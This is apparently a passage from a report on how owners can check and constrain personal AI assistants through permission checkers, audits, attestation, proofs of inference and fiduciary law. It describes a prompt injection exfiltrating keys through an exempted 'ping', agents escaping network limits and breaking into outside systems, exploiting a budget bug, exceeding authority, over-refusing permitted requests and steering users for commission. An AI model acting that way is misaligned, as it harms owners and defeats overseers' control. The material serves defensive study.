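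Newer models do better on permissions. Vatsa and colleagues wrote 200 requirements for which they already had a correct rulebook. GPT-6-Luna matched it exactly in 66% of cases when it translated the requirements directly, and in 89% when it used their system of floors and ceilings. In 19 of the remaining cases, the rulebook passed every check but was still wrong because the approved limits were wrong, and in 17 of those, the limits required the rulebook to allow something it should have refused. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet measured how well human reviewers would catch such errors.

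One helpful check is to translate each formal rule back into English and have another model compare it with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this check found 26 of 31 errors while sending 10.5% of the sentences to a person. Ana could do some of the checking herself. If she read "The assistant may buy anything for $300 or less without asking", she might notice that she had never agreed to that.

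Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated nearly the whole process. One model writes Cedar rules, a program rejects those that are invalid or contradictory, and other models judge whether the meaning is right. They applied this to 88 rules for an assistant that handles medical records, only 23 of which Hong and colleagues had coded by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of the assistant against their rules, plus some rules from Hong and colleagues' code.

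The resulting rulebook was very strict. It blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the assistant tried to change a record during ordinary tasks not designed to provoke misconduct. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the rules, but it could equally mean that the rulebook would make the assistant almost useless. The two rules that blocked the most actions required the assistant to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change. A live assistant might have done both after a refusal, but a replay can't show that. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the assistant could still finish, and they warn that developers turn protections off completely when they interfere too often.

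### Ways around the checker

A correct rulebook protects Ana only if every action has to pass the checker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted "ping", which tests a network connection. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of the address it pinged.

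In a more serious case, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. For Ana, the weak point might be an airline's website that has her card on file, because a purchase there would bypass the assistant's payment check. A limit on the card itself would still apply to that purchase.

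The checker can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a program for controlling agents' budgets. An early version kept running after the dollar budget had run out. It also accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving another agent a negative share. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, eleven proposed systems define their rules formally, but none comes with a proof that it enforces them correctly. When a company calls such a system "provable", a customer should ask whether the proof covers the rules or the program that applies them.

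### The cost in unfinished tasks

When a checker refuses an action, the assistant still has to find another way to finish the task. Sah tested two fairly small models on airline and shopping tasks. The checks stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a refusal, the better model recovered at most 21% of the time. Sah calls this problem the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues consider it the most important finding about enforcement in their review, but note that it rests on a single study.

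Hong and colleagues found no such loss. With the checks in place, GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on tasks for an in-car assistant, and from 68% to 70% on the airline tasks, though the second gain could be due to chance. They suggest that the error messages helped by showing the model which rule its action had broken, so it could try something else. Sah's models were much weaker than GPT-5, which may explain most of the difference.

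A refusal can also come too late. Under the 24-hour limit, the checker would let the assistant buy Ana's ticket to Lisbon and then stop it from buying the ticket home. If she didn't answer in time, she could be left with a one-way ticket she couldn't refund.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system in November that deals with this by checking the whole plan before the assistant acts. A model drafts formal rules from written ones, and people correct them, which took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks. For each request, the model writes a plan as a flowchart, with the tools to use and the conditions for each branch. A verifier tries to prove that no path through the flowchart breaks a rule or gets stuck. If the proof fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. In Ana's case, a plan to buy both tickets without asking her would fail before the assistant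 bought either. The verifier can also enforce required actions, such as reading a file back after changing it, whereas a program that only blocks actions can't require the assistant to take one.

The assistant may depart from its plan, so Soteria also checks each action as it happens. With verified plans alone, GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks. With both checks, none of the four models tested broke any rule in 207 tasks. The design should guarantee this result, because the program enforces the same formulas that define a violation. The researchers also corrected some wrong formulas and added missing ones while reviewing the results.

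For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the results were:

| Tasks | Finished without Soteria | Finished without Soteria and with no violation | Finished with Soteria | Cost per task without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | 64% | 52% | 88% | $0.32 and $0.80 |
| 114 shopping tasks | 54% | 46% | 90% | $0.37 and $0.64 |
| 43 tasks with files and documents | 30% | 12% | 19% | $0.97 and $0.43 |

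On the airline and shopping tasks, planning made the model safer and more useful, at roughly twice the price. On the file tasks, the model finished 8 of 43 with Soteria and 13 without it, though only 5 of those 13 were free of violations. An owner who doesn't care much about the broken rules would see the drop from 13 to 8 as a loss.

Spending limits have a more obvious drawback. In *APEX* (2026), limits cut an agent's spending on online services by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of its requests succeeded. Blocking the other requests was good if they were wasteful, but comparing sums with a limit doesn't show whether they were.

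### When a fact is only probable

A checker can read a price exactly, but it can't look up whether a document is sensitive. Ana's passport number is sensitive if the recipient is a stranger, but an airline needs it. In the rule language of *Sapien* (2026), ordinary code checks the order of actions and the data they carry, while a language model judges terms like "sensitive", so any guarantee depends on that model's judgment.

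The simplest approach is to set a cut-off, such as treating a message as sensitive if a classifier gives it a probability of at least 50%. Two messages at 45% and 25% would both pass. But if the assistant sends both, and whether one is sensitive is independent of whether the other is, there is a 59% chance that at least one is sensitive (1 − 0.55 × 0.75).

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probabilities through everything the agent does. In an example adapted from the paper's main one, Ana's assistant combines two of her files and emails the result to a hotel. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, so the assistant runs it through a tool that removes private details but fails 10% of the time. The second file has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and the assistant includes it unchanged.

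If all these events are independent, the probability of a leak from the first file is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of any leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.

But these chances may not be independent, since the tool might fail only on sensitive files. The first file's risk could then be as high as 10%. The two leaks might also never happen together, which would make the total 10% + 20% = 30%. If Ana's assistant had to stop at 30%, it would send the email under the first calculation and block it under the second. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the worst case because it holds however the chances are related.

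Finding the exact worst case takes exponentially more work as the record grows, so the method computes an estimate that can be too high but never too low. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on records from two collections of agent tasks. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were blocked correctly. A calculation that assumed independence missed up to 40% of the dangerous actions. But these tests used small cases with randomly generated probabilities, so they checked the arithmetic but not the ability to recognise a sensitive file.

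The method also gets less useful over time, as the assistant combines more files. If it combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the chance that the result contains something sensitive could be as high as 100%, so it would have to ask Ana every time it sent anything based on them. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often, which is doubtful if strangers write some of Ana's mail.

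### What rules about actions leave out

Hong and colleagues found that program code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three sets of rules for specialised assistants, nearly always with simple checks. The remaining requirements concerned tone, not making things up, following a procedure, and common sense. For example, an airline's assistant must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code that blocked compensation until the customer typed the exact word "compensation" would enforce a different rule, because it would also block compensation for a customer who asked for "some money back".

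Ordinary words for money can be vague too. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) describes a survey of what people mean by "about" a certain price, in which the typical range ran from 17% below that price to 13% above it. If Ana had said "about $300", she could have meant anything from $249 to $339, and a programmer would have to pick one number.

Checkable rules are harder to write for personal assistants than for specialised ones. Of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents that Hong and colleagues reviewed, none contained a general set of rules exact enough to check. Ana could list her rules for payments, but she would struggle to list her rules for replying to her sister.

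Some people would conclude that limits on actions are the only provable part worth having, and they have a strong case. Hong and colleagues argue that where one mistake can do great damage, a company needs to know whether it can rule out certain actions, not how an agent usually behaves. Ana can also read a rulebook, but not a model's weights. If she tightens the rulebook, the new version can't allow anything the old one forbade.

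The objection is that owners don't mean rule-following when they talk about shared values. A checker would approve every flight under $300, including the partner airline's slower one, and it can't check whether the assistant's reasons for recommending that flight are true. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly excludes flattery and deception by models from its scope. A perfect checker would also have approved the message in which Matt Robb's Muse gave out his address.

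The objection seems right that a proof about permitted actions is no evidence for or against the claim that an assistant shares its owner's values. The proof does limit how much Ana can lose if the claim is false, but this protection takes some of her time. With a limit of $0, the assistant's values would hardly affect her bank balance, but she would have to approve every purchase, even a bus ticket. If she raises the limit to $300, the assistant can do more without her, and the quality of each purchase under $300 depends on the model.

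## Keeping the evidence valid once the assistant is in use

A spending limit written in program code stays in force when the assistant's model changes, but test results may no longer apply. They describe the assistant with the weights, provider instructions and notes about Ana that it had on the day of the test. Any of these can change within a week, and so can Ana, for instance if a new job makes her time worth more to her.

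### What changes after the tests

Providers often change a model without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. One of them, DeepSeek, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Providers also change the parts around the model, such as its instructions, safety filters and the software that decides which model handles a request. Any of these changes could affect Ana as much as new weights would.

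*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which software can reach a model, by querying them every hour for more than four months. It reports 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year. But providers differed a lot, with nine suspected changes on 14 endpoints at Fireworks and none on 19 at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

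These figures don't show whether any model treated its users better or worse afterwards, but other cases suggest how much an update could matter. Three times in 2025, X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. In OpenAI's workplace simulations, instructions about when to ask the user prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. Deleting those instructions would presumably undo the improvement, even if the weights stayed the same.

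The assistant's memory can shift its choices even without an update. In the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, three past choices were enough to cause a shift. OpenAI's dots exceeded their authority more often in longer sequences of tasks. Both experiments were short, and an assistant with two years of notes might drift much further or hardly at all.

Suppose Ana books three fast, expensive flights in a month because her father is ill, and the assistant notes that she "prefers the fastest flight". It may keep overspending after he recovers, even though its weights haven't changed since the tester examined them.

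### Recognising a substitute by its answers

A provider could also save money by advertising one model and running a cheaper one. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an audit should rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working when the provider tries to evade it. Substitution does happen among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints its researchers audited, some gave answers that matched the fingerprint of a model other than the one advertised.

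In the cheapest test, used by Chauvin and colleagues, a program sends a model the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even if nothing has changed, so the program compares the averages of 24 hourly samples with those of the next 24. A year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, and in experiments the method could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned these probabilities. The method also can't show what changed, so an alarm is only a reason to run better tests.

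*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test of whether a provider is serving the model it advertises, using only the text of the replies. The auditor runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers choose different randomness settings, which make all the replies more or less surprising together. The method corrects for this shift, then counts the replies that are still very surprising. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor.

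If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 20 of those 200 replies will come from the substitute. The method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints that made no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

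That failure matters to Ana because her provider is more likely to replace one release with another than to switch to another developer's model. Her auditor would also need the provider's hidden instructions, the notes in memory, and a copy of the weights, which no outsider has for a closed model like GPT-6 Astra.

### Attestation and public logs

Providers can offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine that the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how this produces attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what is running. The hardware measures the software that loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The measurement is typically a hash, a short code that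 changes if any part of the software changes. Ana's phone could compare the signed hash with that of the software her auditor tested, and send her mail to the assistant only if they matched. This would identify the whole assistant only if the measured software checked the weights and instructions in the same way.

The protection can run with little loss of speed. On Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% with some standard ones. They work at Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar losses of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

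But customers can rarely get attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the four vendors it covers (Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI) offers it through the interface customers use to reach its models, although Google and Amazon sell protected machines separately. The review estimates that vendors could offer it within two to three years if a regulator required it.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip maker. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys or found a flaw in its firmware could forge the evidence. The objection is fair, but moving that trust still helps Ana if the chip maker has no interest in which airline she flies with.

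A signed hash is useful only if somebody knows which software it belongs to. A public log that the provider can't rewrite later would solve this by listing the hash of every release. If the provider built a special version for Ana, either its hash would be missing from the log and her phone would reject that version, or the hash would be listed and auditors could see it and ask about it. Keeping such a log takes few resources.

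None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in its published evaluations. Seven of them publish numerical safety results to which a deployed model could be linked. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated release that was. Replicate, a hosting company, had the nearest thing to a public log. It identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Without attestation, customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

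### Proofs of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that the model with those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights.

Checking such a proof takes far less work than running the model, because random checks can expose an error anywhere in the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication by the ordinary method takes a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a list of random numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 300 million.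 If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near two billion and the checker draws each number in r from that whole range, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion. Real systems use more elaborate checks, which also cover the steps between multiplications and don't require the checker to have the tables.

The time needed to produce proofs has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, or 0.023 seconds per token. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. It handles a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype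 for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

Proving still takes much more processor time than running the model, about 72 to 94 times as much with FlashProve. Solberg puts the price of proving at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If Ana's assistant takes 10,000 actions a year and each needs one such request, the proofs would cost $640 a year, compared with $240 for a $20-a-month subscription.

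These prototypes also don't yet fit the services people use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and a long email thread can exceed that. It proves what a version of the model that uses whole numbers would output if it always picked the most likely token, but commercial services use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

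Sable covers random sampling and up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. Sable's whole-number version of the model picked the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Because the two versions differ, a provider would have to serve Ana the whole-number version, and her tester would have to test that version too.

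Song proposes leaving the service unchanged and checking random samples of its work. By default, the design tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the computation. If half of it were bad, 105 random checks would all miss the problem with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing once. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth raises the number of checks from 105 to 691. The commitment includes the provider's hidden instructions, which would be valuable for Ana, but the proof doesn't cover whether outside tools report the truth, so an airline's website could still give the assistant a false price.

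These methods can stop a provider from having one assistant tested and giving Ana another, but they provide no evidence about the assistant's values. If Ana's assistant passed its tests by recognising them, a perfect proof would show only that the same assistant is still running. A provider could even commit to a model together with an instruction to favour a partner airline, then prove with every reply that the model had received that instruction.

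### When to test again

Abraham and Bucknall propose three events that should oblige a provider to disclose a change or repeat its evaluations: a large shift in what the model can do, a measurable drift in its answers to fixed prompts, and a change to a component such as its instructions or tools. For a personal assistant, changes in its memory and its owner matter too. Ana's tester could use a schedule like this:

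| What has happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider installs new weights | The whole exam, the matched pairs and the search for hidden aims |
| The provider changes instructions, tools or routing | The matched pairs about commission and personal data, and a test of the payment check |
| Monitoring detects a change that nobody announced | A short sample of tests, then the full set if anything fails |
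| Six months pass, or the notes about Ana grow a lot | Old requests, once with the old notes and once with the new ones |
| Ana's circumstances change | The questions about her values, then the exam against her new answers |

After an update, a small sample of the full test set can show whether more testing is needed. If the update raised the failure rate from 1% to 5%, 60 independent tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. But an assistant that still failed 1% of the time would have a 45% chance of failing at least once, so a single failure justifies running the full set but not getting rid of the assistant.

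Suppose the assistant acted as if Ana's hour were worth $40 in January and $55 in June. To find the cause, the tester can give the June model January's notes. If it goes back to $40, the new notes probably caused the change, and Ana can correct them herself. If it stays at $55, the cause is more likely the model or the provider's instructions, which only the provider can fix. If the provider keeps old versions, the tester can also check the result by running the January model with June's notes.

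The provider should know the standard, including Ana's rules and how the tester will grade the results, but it shouldn't know the test cases. If it did, it could train the model to pass them, perhaps unintentionally. Abraham and Bucknall recommend rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. The tester also needs some unchanged cases to compare one version with the next, but these gradually become less secret because every run sends them to the provider's servers. A sensible compromise might be to use 100 old cases and 100 new ones each time, and retire the oldest regularly.

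A tester may also need the developer's permission, because six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

### Giving the assistant a contract

Few owners would pay for all this, and some of it requires access that only the provider can give. Another approach is to make the provider legally responsible for the assistant's disloyalty, so that an owner has some protection even without a proof.

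Providers don't currently accept that responsibility. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepts a duty of loyalty to the user. The terms mostly leave the customer with the risk of relying on the product, by warning about accuracy and limiting the company's liability. Paying for a better tier generally doesn't change this.

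Greenwood proposes that companies that build agents promise specific behaviour that an outsider can check. For example, "make no recommendation influenced by a seller's payment without disclosing it" is much easier to test than "act in good faith". A second document lists what the owner has authorised, such as spending limits and approved shops.

To test this, Greenwood put such duties and permissions into the instructions of GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and gave it 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Another model judged the replies. The assistant passed 33 of the consumer scenarios and all of the business ones. In all seven failures, it refused to do something it was allowed to do. When asked to recommend a restaurant, it replied that it could only deal with approved vendors like Apple and Amazon, although that rule applied only to purchases.

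The results contain very little evidence of loyalty. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only two of the consumer scenarios. The assistant passed both, but two passes rule out only failure rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. It also passed all 40 checks on whether it offered a chance to confirm a purchase, but some of those scenarios had no purchase to confirm.

Greenwood couldn't pin the test to an exact dated version of the model, so a company that relied on the results would have trouble showing that they applied to the model it was running.

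### Making the companies fiduciaries

A contract protects Ana only if her provider offers one. In an August 2026 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), the authors argue that the law should make developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, meaning that they would have to put the user's interests first. The duty would fall on the companies, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would include at least four obligations:

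- Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

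The duty would apply only within the task the user delegated. The authors would start with health care and finance, where the law already recognises such duties, so Ana's flights might not be covered at first. They think existing agency law is unlikely to impose the duty, because it requires the principal to have direct control over the agent. Congress would therefore have to act. Senator Mark Warner has a draft bill, with uncertain prospects, that would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and forbid agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense.

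Owners rarely notice a breach. Suppose a commission makes Ana's assistant recommend the worse flight often enough to cost her $16.20 per booking on average, as in the earlier example. Over 12 bookings she loses $194, too little to justify a lawsuit even if she finds out. Across a million owners like her, the loss is $194 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, and also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. That would help when an agent deletes someone's email, but a company is less likely to report steering that neither it nor its customers have noticed. To detect such steering, regulators would need the matched-pair tests and the power to inspect a provider's instructions and commission contracts.

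The provider's duties to the owner can also conflict with its duties to shareholders, and to the airline, which may be a customer too. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already manage such conflicts, since duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This answers the point about shareholders fairly well, but it is less convincing when one company runs two assistants that are negotiating with each other for different owners. A lawyer can often turn down a second client whose interests conflict with the first's, but a provider with millions of customers can hardly avoid such cases.

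Finally, liability may discourage companies from offering useful products. Greenwood calls it a legitimate worry that full exposure to agency law could be commercially unworkable, but says companies can accept limited duties instead. Many firms that sell software to lawyers already accept such duties, because their customers must keep client communications confidential under legal privilege rules. These firms agree to act only on authorised instructions and to restrict how they use the data.

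That example shows that limited duties can be good business when customers demand them. Consumers may not demand them, which is an argument for legislation. But the seven refusals in Greenwood's test suggest that the worry about usefulness is real. A company that faces penalties for unauthorised actions, but none for needless refusals, has a reason to build an assistant that asks Ana about every bus ticket.

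### How people trust human agents

People have long delegated important decisions to others whose values they couldn't verify. A client can't prove that a lawyer cares about the case, but the law requires the lawyer to put the client's interests ahead of personal gain. This duty of loyalty is easier to establish. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks using information learned from a client. The lawyer breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing, so the client doesn't have to prove harm or show what the lawyer privately felt.

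Clients have other protections too. A lawyer can lose their licence and reputation for misconduct, and colleagues may notice it. The client can limit what the lawyer may do, or get a second opinion. People also know roughly what others want and fear, which helps them judge when someone might be tempted.

Some of this also applies to Ana's assistant. She can limit its permissions and ask a rival company's assistant to check an expensive booking, although the two models may share a bias. But the assistant has no licence or savings to lose, so penalties work only through the company that runs it. Its past record is also less informative than that of a travel agent who has been honest for twenty years and will probably be honest next month, because the provider can replace the assistant's model overnight. One biased model could also cheat millions of people in the same way, far more than the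 few hundred customers a dishonest travel agent might cheat.

An auditor can make a thousand copies of an assistant, offer half of them a commission, and compare the flights they recommend, which nobody can do with a human travel agent.
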